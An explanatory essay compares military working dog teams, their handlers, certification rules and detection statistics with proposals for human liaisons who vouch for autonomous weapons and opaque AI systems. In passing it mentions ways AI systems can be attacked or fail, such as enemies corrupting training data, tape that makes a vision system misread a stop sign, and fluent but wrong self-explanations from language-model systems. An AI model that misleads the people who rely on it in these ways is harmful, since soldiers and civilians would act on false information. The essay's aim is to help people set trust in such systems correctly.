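# Lessons from military working dog teams for people who vouch for AI systems

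## What a working dog team is and what trust means

A military working dog is a dog that an armed force trains for a job, most often guarding, tracking people, or finding drugs and explosives by smell. It works with one handler, who trains with it, directs it, interprets its behaviour and answers for it. Armies test and deploy the two together as a dog team. The US forces have about 1,600 dogs, according to *The Military Working Dog Handler Course* (Skovlund, 2024).

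Most soldiers who walk behind a search dog cannot interpret its behavior, but they rely on it because its handler can and will take responsibility for it. In 2018 Heather Roff and David Danks proposed that a human liaison do the same for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. The liaison would know a system well and tell others when to rely on it. Other writers have extended the idea to opaque systems in general, meaning systems whose users cannot follow how they get from input to output. Whether the comparison is good depends on how a dog, a handler and a unit actually interact.

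### The dog and the people around it

American military working dogs are currently used for security, patrol, tracking, search and rescue, and the detection of drugs and explosives, according to the *Evaluation of the DoD Military Working Dog Program's Management of Canine Welfare* (DoD Office of Inspector General, 2026). German shepherds, Dutch shepherds and Belgian Malinois do most of the patrol and detection work. Retrievers serve as specialist detectors, and the Navy keeps terriers small enough to search a submarine for drugs.

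The U.S. Army's *Military Working Dogs* (2011), a manual for commanders and handlers, mainly divides dogs into those with one task and those with two. A patrol dog works mostly on the leash. It guards perimeters, searches buildings for people, and chases and holds suspects. A dual-purpose dog does all this and also detects either explosives or drugs. A specialised search dog only searches for firearms, ammunition and explosives, and it can work off the leash, well ahead of its handler. The Army warns commanders not to expect a dog to detect an odour it has not trained on.

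The handler feeds, grooms and exercises the dog and trains with it daily. Skovlund describes the 55-day course at Lackland Air Force Base in Texas for new handlers from conventional US forces. Students practise on an ammunition can before they work with the school's dogs, which already know the commands. They receive a dog of their own only when they return to their unit. So the course teaches them to read dogs in general, and they get to know their own dog later. That knowledge is hard to pass on to another handler. According to the Army, a dog that changes handlers at short notice performs significantly worse.

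The trainer and the kennel master also know the team. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Military Working Dog Program* (2022), the trainer is responsible for training, and the kennel master runs the unit's dog programme. The kennel master monitors each team's progress, writes a quarterly summary of how reliable each certified detection team has been, and advises the commander on how to use the teams. Kennel masters must complete a trainer course open only to people who have worked as handlers for at least 18 months. They can therefore judge how well a handler reads a dog, as well as the dog itself.

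The commander owns the dogs and decides how to use them. The supported unit is the infantry, engineers or military police who borrow a team for a mission. Its members may have met the dog only that week.

### One search, from the dog's nose to the unit's decision

Before a mission to search cars at a military checkpoint, the handler briefs the unit on which odours the dog knows, how far from the handler it can work, how well it works at night and what it does when it finds something. At the checkpoint, soldiers stop a car, move the occupants to a safe place, and open the doors, bonnet and boot. The handler sends the dog out off the leash, if possible along the downwind side, where the scent drifts towards it. Other soldiers guard the team. The Army tells them to leave the commands to the handler and to concentrate on security rather than the dog, so the procedure relies on the handler alone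 to watch the dog during the search.

Suppose the dog slows beside a rear wheel and begins to sniff hard. A glossary of dog detection published by NIST, the US standards institute, breaks what follows into stages: a change of behaviour, then interest, then a final response, which for many dogs means sitting or lying down. It defines an alert as a characteristic change in behaviour in response to a trained odour, "as interpreted by the handler", so an alert involves the handler's judgement as well as the dog's behaviour.

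Several things can complicate that judgement. The dog may be hot, tired, or distracted by rubbish or stray animals. Explosives dogs also react to people in hiding, though differently from how they react to explosives. Dogs also respond to traces, such as the odour a bomb-maker's hands leave on a car seat. Soldiers may then take the car apart and find nothing, but the Army does not count the response as false, which is reasonable because the odour was there. As a result, a unit in the field often cannot tell a false alert (a signal that a target is present when it is not) from a correct alert to a trace. Soldiers who judge their handler by what they find in the car will sometimes be wrong.

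The handler tells the search team about the dog's change in behaviour, recalls the dog and follows a procedure to confirm the response. The unit's leader then decides what to do, based on the handler's word and the unit's standing orders. The Army's rules for bomb threats in buildings divide the work sharply. The handler and a spotter who knows the building note the location and leave without touching anything, and bomb disposal specialists take over.

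A dog's failure to alert is also information, and the unit may take a greater risk by relying on it than by relying on an alert. When soldiers raid a building, a dog searches the route up to the entrance, and a breaching team goes in if the dog doesn't alert. A missed charge at the door can kill the people who walk through it, while a false alert at the checkpoint causes an hour's delay and some loss of goodwill.

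The search contains two links of reliance. The handler relies on the dog to respond to the odour, and the unit relies on the handler to read the response and report it. Either link can fail while the other holds. If a dog responds to nine hidden charges in ten, and its handler recognises nine in ten of those responses, the unit hears about 81 charges in a hundred, and from where the soldiers stand the two kinds of miss look identical. The evidence behind the links also differs. A handler has watched the dog every working day for months. The unit has a briefing, whatever it has seen of the handler on earlier missions, and the team's certification, a formal finding after a test that the pair may do a stated task for a stated time. (On the strength of certification and training records, US military law treats a detection team as a "reliable informant" whose response can help to justify a search.)

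The handler also relies on the soldiers. A handler working a dog can hardly use a weapon, so the Army tells units to plan and rehearse the team's protection. The handler asks the soldiers to trust a judgement they cannot check, and trusts them to deal with an enemy the handler is not looking for.

### Trust and its parts

Relying on someone is different from trusting them. A private whose sergeant orders him down a road behind a search dog relies on the dog whether or not he trusts it. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), an experimental study of how people judge human experts, distinguishes the two for this reason, treating trust as something that can influence reliance but isn't equivalent to it.

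Trust is an attitude. The usual definition comes from Denise Rousseau and colleagues, who in 1998 described it as the intention to accept vulnerability based on positive expectations about what another will intend or do. *What does “trust” mean in relation to AI systems?*, a discussion card for British defence researchers, adopts that wording. Trust therefore requires having something at risk, and a person who accepts that risk without positive expectations of the other is only taking a chance.

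People expect different things of those they trust, and *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (Malle and Ullman, 2023) describes an attempt to identify them. Malle and Ullman, psychologists who work on robots, wanted a questionnaire that would also suit people and animals. They first guessed that trust has two dimensions, capacity and personal character. They gave participants 62 words and phrases, such as "skilled" and "honest", and asked where each belonged on a scale between the two. The ratings fell into four clusters, which Malle and Ullman labelled reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. In a second study, participants sorted 32 such words into bins with those four labels, plus a fifth bin for anything that did not fit. For the words that best matched each label, between 51% and 88% of participants chose the same bin.

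The first two dimensions make up performance trust, the expectation that someone or something is capable and reliable. The other two make up moral trust, the expectation that someone or something is sincere and ethical. The HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024), an entry in a catalogue of questionnaires on human-robot interaction, lists the original version's sixteen items. The table sets them beside questions a unit might have about a handler.

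| Group | Dimension | Items on the questionnaire | A unit's question about its handler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance trust | Reliable | reliable, predictable, someone you can count on, consistent | Are the calls as good at the end of a long patrol as at the start? |
| Performance trust | Capable | capable, skilled, competent, meticulous | Can this person tell an alert from a distraction? |
| Moral trust | Sincere | sincere, genuine, candid, authentic | Would we hear about it if the dog were having a bad day? |
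| Moral trust | Ethical | ethical, respectable, principled, has integrity | Would the handler refuse a search that the dog is not fit to do? |

The evidence for two groups is firmer than the evidence for four dimensions. In *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust* (2019), Ullman and Malle assigned 798 participants to 32 conditions in which a robot's behaviour changed for better or worse on one of the four dimensions. Ratings on each dimension responded to the change, but the overall pattern fitted two groups best. In their 2023 paper, Malle and Ullman add that scores on the separate dimensions tend to rise and fall together, with correlations often above 0.5. However, when 92 people sorted trust words into up to six bins of their own choosing, the result pointed to a fifth dimension, benevolence, and a later experiment found that information about an agent's kindness changed ratings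 of benevolence more than the other ratings. People probably make the finer distinctions in their vocabulary but only sometimes in their judgements of a particular robot or person, so only the split between performance and moral trust is firm enough to rely on.

The distinction matters because a system can perform well without being ethical. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, imagines a targeting system that reliably finds and hits enemy vehicles without accounting for the civilians beside them. Wood also doubts that an AI system could be sincere, though he thinks dogs can be sincere with people. The point about AI matters for a liaison even if he is wrong about dogs. Malle and Ullman let people answer "does not fit" to any item, and people use that answer more for simple robots, especially on the moral items. If nobody can sensibly call a machine candid, any candour has to come from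 the liaison beside it.

### From trusting the handler to trusting the dog

Trust is something one party gives another, and trustworthiness is a quality of the party that receives it. A questionnaire like Malle and Ullman's records how trustworthy an agent seems to the person filling it in, but a dog may be more or less trustworthy than it seems.

When the two match, trust is calibrated, meaning it fits how reliable the trusted party is at the specific task. A mine detection dog may be excellent at the depths on which it has trained and poor below them, so a soldier with calibrated trust will follow it across a field where mines are buried at those depths but not one where they may be deeper. Wood similarly argues that the same attack drone could be trustworthy to a regular unit in a conventional war and untrustworthy to peacekeepers. Soldiers who trust a dog too much can walk onto mines,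 and those who trust it too little can spend an afternoon searching by hand a road that it had correctly cleared.

The handler's own trust has a fair chance of being calibrated because it rests on long acquaintance. Wood puts great weight on this, observing that pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, despite knowing less about why animals behave as they do. But he concedes in a footnote that trust based on familiarity may not lead directly to good predictions, and that some technical knowledge is also necessary.

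The soldiers in the unit aren't even acquainted with the dog. Their trust in it comes from trust transfer, in which trust in one party leads to trust in another that the first recommends. They come to think well of the dog because they think well of the handler, who thinks well of it. Transfer can happen without anyone intending it, as when a nervous recruit sees how relaxed the handler is around the dog.

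A person who vouches for a dog or a system deliberately gives others their word that it can be relied on, and accepts blame if it cannot. Handlers learn to accept blame early. An instructor on the Lackland course told Skovlund that when students blame the dog for a mistake, "It was the handler's fault." Accepting blame gives handlers a motive to be careful and honest, which is part of why their word is worth having, but it doesn't improve the dog's sense of smell or the handler's powers of observation.

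So a handler's word is good evidence about a dog only if the handler's beliefs match the dog's real performance and the handler reports those beliefs truthfully. A sincere handler meets the second condition but can still be wrong about the dog. Trust can transfer from handler to dog even when neither condition is met. A popular handler could give a platoon confidence in a mediocre dog, and the platoon would discover the problem while searching a building. The same could happen with a well-liked officer and a piece of software. When is it reasonable for a unit to rely on a system because its members trust the person vouching for it?

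## The proposal to give autonomous weapons a human handler

The idea of a handler for autonomous weapons comes at the end of an argument that soldiers could not otherwise trust such weapons. Roff and Danks (2018), in *Trust but Verify*, reason in four steps:

1. Soldiers can trust equipment as long as it is predictable. Someone who knows what a rifle does when he pulls the trigger needs to know little else about it.
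2. A weapon that deserves to be called autonomous will not be that predictable in the complex, changing conditions of war.
3. Soldiers therefore need a deeper, interpersonal trust in it, which comes from understanding its values, beliefs and dispositions.
4. Armed forces currently acquire, train with and deploy weapons in ways that give soldiers no chance to reach that understanding.

### Thin and thick trust

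In their slides on the same argument, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, Roff and Danks call the two kinds of trust thin and thick. A soldier with thin trust in another knows what the other will do, but only in familiar situations. A soldier with thick trust knows why the other acts, and can use that to predict what the other will do in a situation new to both. A sergeant who knows that a corporal hates leaving anyone behind can guess what the corporal will do in an ambush nobody rehearsed. Soldiers need thick trust in one another because no training can include every situation they will face.

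The weapons Roff and Danks have in mind probably belong to the near future. Such a weapon would recognise changes in its surroundings and plan beyond its immediate goal. Soldiers would have trouble predicting its actions, since it might do something new even in a familiar place. They would also have trouble understanding why it acted, because it has no human beliefs or desires. Roff and Danks conclude that, paradoxically, more autonomy brings less trust, because the ability to adapt that makes a weapon useful in unfamiliar conditions also makes it harder to predict.

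In the Increment interview *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks gives the example of someone who tells a robot to clear a room of hostile forces. That person does not know in advance how the robot will move through the room or whom it will treat as hostile. To trust it in a new situation, Danks says, the person needs to understand what the system prioritises and which actions it can take.

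Some doubt that soldiers need anything like interpersonal trust in a machine. RUSI, a British defence think tank, describes trust in AI as expecting certain behaviour, without reference to intention or morality, although it adds that armed forces must also change their organisation, culture and leadership. Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, reports that American service members' trust in AI partners depends on technical specifications, perceived effectiveness and regulatory oversight, none of which involves knowing a machine's values.

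But Roff and Danks worry about situations that nobody has tested, and what persuades soldiers to trust a machine may be a poor guide to how it will behave in them. Crootof (2018), a legal scholar, points out that armies' training in the law of war assumes a trainee with common sense, a basic morality and the flexibility to apply general rules to new cases. A soldier can guess how a comrade will behave somewhere new partly because the comrade has these qualities, and he cannot assume that a weapon has them.

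Roff and Danks are probably right that something is missing, but their own argument makes it hard to say what could fill the gap. If words like "belief" and "desire" need not apply to the machine, appointing a specialist to understand its beliefs and desires will not help. Learning the machine's dispositions looks more promising. A person could learn that a system tends to misjudge distances in fog without settling whether it believes anything.

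Roff and Danks suggest three changes. An army could make a specialised soldier the weapon's handler, as it does with working animals. It could have the whole unit train with the weapon, in boot camp or on low-stakes missions. It could also change how it develops and buys weapons, so that everyone understands the systems and their uses. They think armies may need all three. Only the handler spares the other soldiers from learning about the machine themselves, so this option also leaves them the most dependent on the handler's word.

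Retellings of the proposal sometimes leave out the handler. The British discussion card *What does “trust” mean in relation to AI systems?* lists three proposals: operator training, transparent design and continuous evaluation. It matches each to a requirement in JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 guidance on dependable AI. A ministry can fit these into its existing procedures, but a person who answers to one unit for one system would be a new kind of post.

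### Wood's case for familiarity

Wood, writing in July 2026, works out what that post would involve. He too calls the liaison a handler.

Wood argues against the view that people can trust an opaque system only once they can see how it works, since people trust one another despite being opaque to one another. He also doubts that software which explains an AI's outputs will solve the problem, because the explanations can be as opaque as the system and help only people who already trust them. A system that offers bad explanations may lose more trust than one that offers none. Wood allows that explanations could help a liaison who already knows the system well, but he warns that they could also create a false sense of security and dull the liaison's instincts.

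Wood thinks familiarity matters more. Pilots and tank commanders often feel that something is wrong with their machine before they can say what it is. He finds the dog a more useful comparison than two others because a dog is trainable and often reliable but can still disobey. Some writers have likened autonomous weapons to child soldiers, but children in war are too unpredictable, and the moral horror of using them affects how people see the rest of the comparison. Others speak of centaurs, half human and half horse, but the image of a single fused creature hides the possibility that the system will act against the human's wishes.

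Wood's liaison starts working with the system while it is still in training. The liaison learns what data it trains on, which mistakes it makes and how engineers correct them, and tries to trick or break it. Someone who has broken a system several times knows something about its limits, and also learns that its training covered only certain environments. Wood compares a person who skips this stage to someone who buys a trained dog and expects it to obey.

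Real dog teams are less close than this, since new handlers meet their own dog only after the Lackland course and get to know it through daily work. A liaison might likewise manage without having seen a system's early training, but would need a comparable period of practice with the finished system, including its mistakes. For some systems this may be the only option, since nobody can read all the text on which a large language model trains.

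When the system deploys, the liaison can refuse to use it. An officer may order an attack, but the liaison must judge whether the laws of war permit using the system in those circumstances, and must halt the strike if the danger to civilians is too great. Wood expects the liaison's gut feelings to help here because they are faster than checking data. For machines, his support for this is mostly the example of experienced operators, which may not apply to liaisons. A pilot flies for hundreds of hours and regularly finds out whether a hunch was right, but the liaison for a weapon that seldom fires would find out much less often, except in exercises.

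Danks is also more cautious about how late a person can stop a weapon. In the Increment interview he warns that an adversary will try to press any off button, and that nobody may be able to recall a weapon once its mission has begun. He therefore wants a person to decide before launch whether the weapon should go. The liaison would then lose much of a dog handler's role during a search, which is to watch the dog and call it back if necessary. Instead, the liaison would have to predict the weapon's behaviour without being able to observe it during the mission.

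Wood wants the liaison to stay involved after the mission by helping technicians find faults, learning what they changed, and having some say over retraining. This is sensible, partly because a liaison who does not know about a repair is vouching for the system as it was before the repair.

### Differences that Wood concedes

Wood lists several differences between AI systems and dogs, and some of them weaken the comparison more than he acknowledges.

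One AI may run on many weapons at once, so a single mistake can affect all of them. Suppose that 100 dogs each miss a charge in one search out of 100, for unrelated reasons. On a day when every dog does one search, about one of them will fail. If 100 drones instead share software that fails only in weather that comes one day in 100, their average failure rate is the same, but they all fail on the same day. After 99 days with one of these drones, a liaison would still have a better than one in three chance of never having seen the problem. Wood concludes that people must control such systems much more closely than they control dogs.

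Shared software also has an advantage. *Birds of a Different Feather Flock Together* (Cohen, Grimm and colleagues, 2025) compares dog handlers with X-ray operators at airport security. Handlers often work only with specific dogs, because reliability and trust depend on the pair, while X-ray operators typically rotate between machines because they know what to expect of the technology in general. If copies of an AI system are identical, liaisons could also rotate, as X-ray operators do, and pool what they have learned. But then the army would have less need for the close individual bond that Wood takes from dog teams.

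The causes of error differ too. Dogs make mistakes out of fear or excitement, usually in response to something that has just happened. An AI system may fail because of a programming error, electronic jamming, or training data that was poor or that an enemy had deliberately corrupted. An AI's mistake is more likely than a dog's to reveal a fault that will recur. The liaison must therefore look for different signs, as Wood says, and there may not always be any. A frightened dog usually looks frightened. But Danks mentions that pieces of tape can make a self-driving car's vision system mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. A passenger in that car might notice nothing until it failed to stop.

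People in dog teams become fond of their dogs, but Wood would like soldiers not to become attached to machines in the same way, because an army wants to be able to lose a machine in place of a soldier. Wood repeats two stories from American bomb disposal units. One soldier brought in a robot for repair with tears in his eyes and asked whether the shop could put "Scooby-Doo" back together. Another ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a disabled robot. Selinger's *How we treat animals will inform our future with robots* describes work by the MIT researcher Kate Darling on how easily people bond with robots that have even basic lifelike features.

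Wood suggests pairing the liaison with the AI program and loading the program into a vehicle shortly before a mission, so that the army could lose the vehicle without losing the liaison's partner. That might stop people from running into gunfire, but someone fond of a program may still make excuses for it. The philosopher Robert Sparrow objected to robot pets on related grounds in *The march of the robot dogs*, arguing that people who indulge in sentiment about them violate a weak duty to see the world accurately. The duty may well be weak for an owner alone at home, but it is much stronger for a liaison, because other people will act on what the liaison sees.

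Wood advises liaisons to treat the system as a collaborator whether or not it is really an agent, but also to understand that it is not an agent, at least not yet. He admits that balancing the two will be a lasting problem for training. He adds that programmers could give a system the outward cues of sincerity, but liaisons who regard those cues as mere programming may trust the system less.

### Dogs in robotics and in military ethics

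Robotics researchers were using animals as a model before Roff and Danks wrote. *Human-Animal Teaming as a Model for Human-AI-Robot Teaming* (Lum, 2023) draws on work by Billings, Phillips and their colleagues from 2012 onwards. In their account, a person who works with an animal, such as a drug-detection dog, gives it instructions and receives alerts or other signs from it. Trust depends on knowing how the animal will respond and on interpreting its behaviour, which takes frequent interaction. The person must also remember that the animal's reactions come from instinct and training.

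Phillips and colleagues also favoured the comparison because most people have dealt with far more animals than robots, and so recognise an animal's limits more easily. Lum hopes that robots modelled on working animals would let people use that experience, become less frustrated when the robot fails, and trust it about as much as it deserves. This is plausible as long as the robot fails in roughly the ways an animal would. If it fails differently, expectations based on dogs could mislead people. Wood accepts that the comparison with such a familiar animal might reduce scrutiny or encourage unwarranted trust.

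One of the similarities on Lum's list has also dated quickly. She notes that neither animals nor robots can communicate with people in natural language, but systems built on language models now can. Such a system could explain itself to a unit directly, without a liaison, and its explanation could be fluent but wrong. Dog teams offer no experience with this problem, because dogs can't give a platoon verbal explanations that a handler would need to correct.

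Writers on military ethics have also used dogs to argue that autonomous weapons are less new than critics think. Matthew Hipple, a US naval officer, observes in The Strategy Bridge's *Autonomous Weapons* (2017) that a war dog fits the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. He thinks people control machines more fully than they control dogs. Engineers decide what a machine can do and can reproduce it exactly, whereas training a dog is imperfect and has to start over with each animal. But Hipple is describing machines that, like a landmine, do only what their designers intended, and thin trust is enough for those. Roff and Danks are concerned with machines that adapt.

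*The Robot Dogs of War* (Baker, 2021) compares autonomous weapons with mercenaries and military working dogs. Baker concludes that some of the most common ethical objections to the weapons are overstated, misguided or dependent on outside circumstances. He returned to the comparison in a short book, *Should We Ban Killer Robots?*, which covers war dogs and mercenaries in its first chapter and trust and reliability in its second.

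The precedent shows that armies have long accepted some unpredictability in what they send into battle. But they accept it from dogs under particular conditions: a handler stays close, a leash or muzzle is available, and one dog can do only limited harm. The precedent applies to an autonomous weapon only if the weapon meets similar conditions.

### Whether robots should be compared with animals at all

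Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio argued in 2018 that comparing robots to animals is misleading. According to ViSmedia's *Robots Should not be Treated Like Animals*, they grant that both seem alien to us, can be trained, can help or harm, and are things people become attached to. But animals are living organisms that feel and suffer, unlike robots, which are machines. They think this difference undermines the comparison when people use it to decide what moral status robots have or who is liable for the harm robots do.

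Johnson and Verdicchio's argument about liability also rests on knowledge and control. In a passage the philosopher John Danaher quotes in *Are robots like animals?* (2019), they say that humans create a robot entirely, have complete knowledge of its circuits, and write its instructions, while an animal's owner only trains a creature that comes from nature. If that is right, an army that wants to know what its weapon will do should ask the engineers, and a liaison with a feel for the machine is a poor substitute.

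Danaher replies that nobody has complete knowledge of a modern robot. Teams assemble it from hardware and software that others made, and some of the software is opaque even to experts. This reply has grown stronger since 2019, because a large neural network's behaviour comes mostly from training rather than from instructions someone wrote. Engineers still know things a liaison does not, such as what the training data contained, but they cannot tell what the system will do just by inspecting it.

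Danaher also points out that people could control animals far more tightly than they do. The neuroscientist José Delgado once stopped a charging bull by radio, through electrodes in its brain. Owners do not do this to their pets, probably because it would be cruel. So the suffering that Johnson and Verdicchio emphasise limits what a handler may do to a dog. If they are right that machines do not suffer, a liaison can test a system until it fails, thousands of times, or shut it down on a mild suspicion. This difference helps anyone who wants good evidence before vouching for a system.

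Wood does not answer Johnson and Verdicchio by name, but his stated aim suggests a reply. He says earlier writers mostly used animals to ask what robots are or whether they are agents, while he uses them to improve how people work with machines. Someone can adopt a handler's habits of close acquaintance and constant watchfulness without believing that a drone is a kind of animal. This answers the objection about moral status, but not the practical objections about shared flaws and missing warning signs. A handler's habits can still be a bad guide if the machine behaves too little like the animal.

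### What the liaison can pass on to the unit

A liaison who has done everything Wood asks will know a good deal about when a system is likely to fail. This is more than knowing its average performance, but it falls short of thick trust. Wood says liaisons need not know the mechanism behind a system's behavior, and that people who really know a system also know they cannot be sure how it will behave in a new environment. Roff and Danks think thin trust is no longer enough in such environments.

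The other soldiers can have thick trust in the liaison, a person whose motives they understand, and can reasonably predict that a careful liaison will refuse a doubtful launch even in circumstances nobody rehearsed. Their beliefs about the weapon itself are still second-hand. The liaison can tell them that it performs badly near power lines, but cannot give them the months of practice that would let them notice the next problem themselves.

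Second-hand trust has been good enough for search dogs, partly because of their job. A search dog supplies information about a few odours, and people decide what to do with it. The unit doesn't need to know the dog's values, because the dog does not choose whom to attack. A combat assault dog, the kind Wood has in mind, is a harder case, but its handler is normally near enough to call it off. If an AI system had an equally narrow job and a person decided what to do with its reports, a liaison's word could serve the unit in much the same way. An autonomous weapon, however, chooses whom to attack. Once it is beyond recall in a place unlike any where the liaison has seen it work, the soldiers still have thick trust in the liaison, but the liaison is guessing how the weapon will behave.

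## How dog teams are certified, and how AI models are accredited

A dog team brings a certification and a file of records, so a unit that borrows the team does not have to rely on the handler's word alone. The U.S. Air Force sets the rules for both in DAFI 31-121, an instruction from February 2022. The Air Force certifies the dog and the handler as a pair, so a handler who takes on a new dog has to certify again with that dog.

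### Two tests and a commander's signature

The Air Force sorts patrol tasks by importance. The critical ones include obeying basic commands from 50 feet away, with no more than one correction in every five commands, and tolerating gunfire without trying to flee or bite someone. For dogs that do bite work, chasing, biting and letting go are also critical. A dog that cannot tolerate gunfire cannot work at all. If a dog fails a critical bite task, the squadron commander must order in writing that nobody release it against a person until it has retrained and passed, but it can still search for explosives in the meantime. Its handler might therefore be entitled to vouch for its search work but not its bite work.

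Detection teams are instead graded by percentage. In formal tests, explosives teams must score 95% and drug teams 90%. In everyday training, teams need only 50% a month on each odour, so they can attempt harder problems without risking their formal score.

The first formal test is the validation. The kennel master tests the team on every available odour, with at least two trials for each and one search where there is nothing to find. The trials must take place in at least three kinds of location, such as vehicles, aircraft, luggage and open ground. Teams repeat the validation at least every 180 days, and explosives teams must also pass one before they deploy. Chapter 5 of the instruction, which sets these standards, does not require a blind test, in which the handler does not know where the samples are.

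The examiner usually comes from the same kennel as the team. A kennel master is well qualified to judge a dog team but is also responsible for how well the unit's teams perform, and so has some reason to want them to pass. The Air Force is stricter when a unit trains a patrol dog in detection itself. The person who qualifies the dog must then be an "unbiased party" who has completed both handler and trainer courses. Routine validations seem to need impartiality just as much.

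The second test is the certification. Within 30 days of the validation, the team demonstrates its work on every substance it knows. The official who can authorise searches on the base, normally the installation commander, watches the demonstration. That official can delegate this task once, to someone no lower than the squadron commander, but must certify the team in writing.

The commander probably knows much less about dogs than the kennel master, and the signature mainly serves a legal purpose. Only a certified team's response can help justify a search. For this reason, a drug team must be certified before it starts work, while an explosives team may start after validation if the base intends to certify it within 30 days. Patrol teams need only validation, and squadrons organised for contingency operations do not have to certify their teams. Validation is therefore the more important test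 for a soldier who wants to know whether a team can find bombs.

The other services have their own rules, but all four share one instruction for the whole programme, the U.S. Air Force's *DoD Military Working Dog (MWD) Program* (2019), which the Air Force amended in April 2025. The Army's regulation, AR 190-12, dates from October 2019, and the U.S. Army's *Canine Holistic Health and Fitness* (2025) still cites that edition. The Marines' current manual is part of the U.S. Marine Corps' *MCO 5585.5A* (2020).

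An older Marine Corps example suggests a similar routine, with someone more junior signing off. *PMO military working dogs re-certified* (Tuthill, 2005) describes an annual certification at which the provost marshal, the head of the base's police, certified four dogs after they found nine hidden explosive substances in an empty building and a car nearby.

### What ends a certification

An Air Force certification lasts a year at most, and a change of handler ends it sooner. The new pair has 90 days to meet the detection standards. The old pair's certification stays valid for 30 days after their last detection training, unless they fell below the standard on their last problem together. This lets a base reunite them for an urgent job. A commander who takes over the power to authorise searches can accept the existing certifications or ask every team to demonstrate again. A commander at another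 base can accept a visiting team after reviewing its file.

A team also loses its validation and certification if it goes 30 days without training on one of its odours, and it then goes into remedial training. A team that scores too low must retrain for at least 15 days and then pass both tests again.

As an exception to the rule about pairs, the kennel master or trainer may search with another handler's dog in an emergency bomb threat, but only for explosives. The kennel master decides whether to allow this based on knowledge of the dog and the situation. The Army warns that a dog usually works worse for someone new, but a kennel master facing a bomb threat may have no better option.

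If retraining fails, the kennel master can start to decertify the dog. The usual grounds are a lasting medical problem, too little progress after 30 working days of remedial training, or a newly arrived dog that cannot manage a critical task within 120 days. The kennel master prepares a package, which the squadron commander endorses and sends to the Air Force's programme manager. It includes:

- the apparent cause of the problem
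- a veterinarian's opinion on whether the dog's health explains it
- a detailed summary of the retraining
- the dog's training and search records
- its score on each odour
- its weight and its reward schedules.

The training squadron at Lackland reviews the case and may take the dog back. If more training solves the problem, the dog can recertify and return to work.

This is a thorough investigation of the dog. For patrol failures, the Air Force also wants the unit to establish whether the dog or the handler is at fault before asking for guidance. But chapter 5 has no equivalent procedure for a handler who reads dogs badly. Such a handler could be given several dogs in turn before anyone noticed the pattern, although someone could find it in the records.

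### The records that travel with the team

Every duty day, the handler fills in one form for patrol work and another for detection. The detection form lists each search, where it took place, how the dog responded and what people found. The handler signs the forms at the end of the month and the kennel master countersigns them.

Handlers thus record the evidence about their own teams. The Air Force describes the validation as a way to verify the entries on these forms. If a handler has logged near-perfect searches for months and the team then misses four of 18 samples, the kennel master should doubt the accuracy of the log as well as the dog's ability.

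Each quarter, the kennel master issues a statement of reliability for the team, which lists the team's validation score and the hours it has spent searching each kind of area, in training and on real jobs. The team takes the statement with it when it works away from home. A platoon leader who reads that a team has spent sixty hours searching vehicles and two hours searching open ground would have good reason to ask the handler about this before following the dog down a dirt road.

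The kennel master keeps the statement in what the Air Force calls a probable cause folder, because its contents support the legal case for a search. The folder also holds the training plan, at least three months of search records and a memorandum on the certification. The official who authorises searches has to review the folder every quarter and sign to confirm the review.

A dog team's detection rate has to come from training and tests, because records of real searches can't show what the dog missed. A trainer knows where the samples are and can count the ones the dog didn't find, but on a real search nobody knows what the dog walked past. A team could have a spotless operational record because it finds everything or because there was never a bomb to find.

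### How much a pass proves

Suppose a team finds 19 of 20 hidden samples, exactly 95%. Its true detection rate, the share it would find over thousands of similar trials, could be a good deal higher or lower. The exact 95% confidence interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. Its lower end is the rate *p* at which a team would find 19 or more out of 20 only 2.5% of the time:

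20*p*¹⁹(1 − *p*) + *p*²⁰ = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.751

Its upper end is the rate at which a team would find 19 or fewer only 2.5% of the time:

1 − *p*²⁰ = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.999

The interval therefore runs from 75.1% to 99.9%. The team might miss one bomb in four, or hardly any.

The Air Force's own minimum test is slightly shorter, at 18 trials. It has two trials for each of the nine odours on which the Air Force authorises explosives dogs to train, including TNT, C-4 and potassium chlorate. One miss gives a score of 94.4%, which is below the pass mark, so a team that takes the minimum test has to find every sample. Even with a perfect score, the confidence interval for the team's true detection rate starts at 81.5%. To show with the same confidence that its true rate is at least 95%, a team would have to find 72 samples out of 72. If each of the Marines' dogs in 2005 found all nine substances,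 the interval for each dog would start at 66%.

A short test with a high pass mark also fails many good teams. If the trials are independent and equally difficult, a team with a true detection rate of 95% has only a 40% chance of finding all 18 samples. The chance is 15% for a team at 90% and about 2% for a team at 80%. A single attempt therefore stops most poor teams, but teams that fail can retrain and try again. A team that stayed at 90% would have a nearly even chance of passing at least once in four attempts.

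The trials are not really independent, since a dog that can no longer recognise one odour will probably miss both samples of it. Two finds out of two are also very weak evidence about any single odour, because the interval for that odour starts at 16%.

Kennels have a practical reason to keep tests short, because explosives are awkward and dangerous to hide. The training log covers far more trials, so it is the natural place to look for more evidence. But trainers vary the difficulty on purpose, so a team that scores 70% on hard problems may be better than one that scores 95% on easy ones. The scores therefore need interpreting, and the kennel master who set the problems is the obvious person to do it.

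### How often an alert is right

A detection rate is the share of bombs that a team finds. But soldiers whose dog has just alerted need to know what share of alerts are right, which depends heavily on how common bombs are.

Suppose a team detects 95% of bombs and falsely alerts on 5% of clean items, and one item in 1,000 holds a bomb. Among 100,000 items there are 100 bombs, of which the team finds 95. It also alerts on 4,995 of the 99,900 clean items. Of its 5,090 alerts, 95 are right, or about 1.9%. The table shows how this share changes when the team's detection rate stays at 95%.

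| Items with a bomb | 5% false alerts | 1% false alerts | 0.1% false alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 68% | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 49% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% | 8.7% | 49% |

With the same skill in both places, a team could be right in two out of three alerts at a house that intelligence officers already suspect, and wrong in almost all its alerts at a routine checkpoint. Soldiers at the checkpoint might conclude that the dog was useless, so a handler who wants to keep their trust would do well to explain the arithmetic before the first search.

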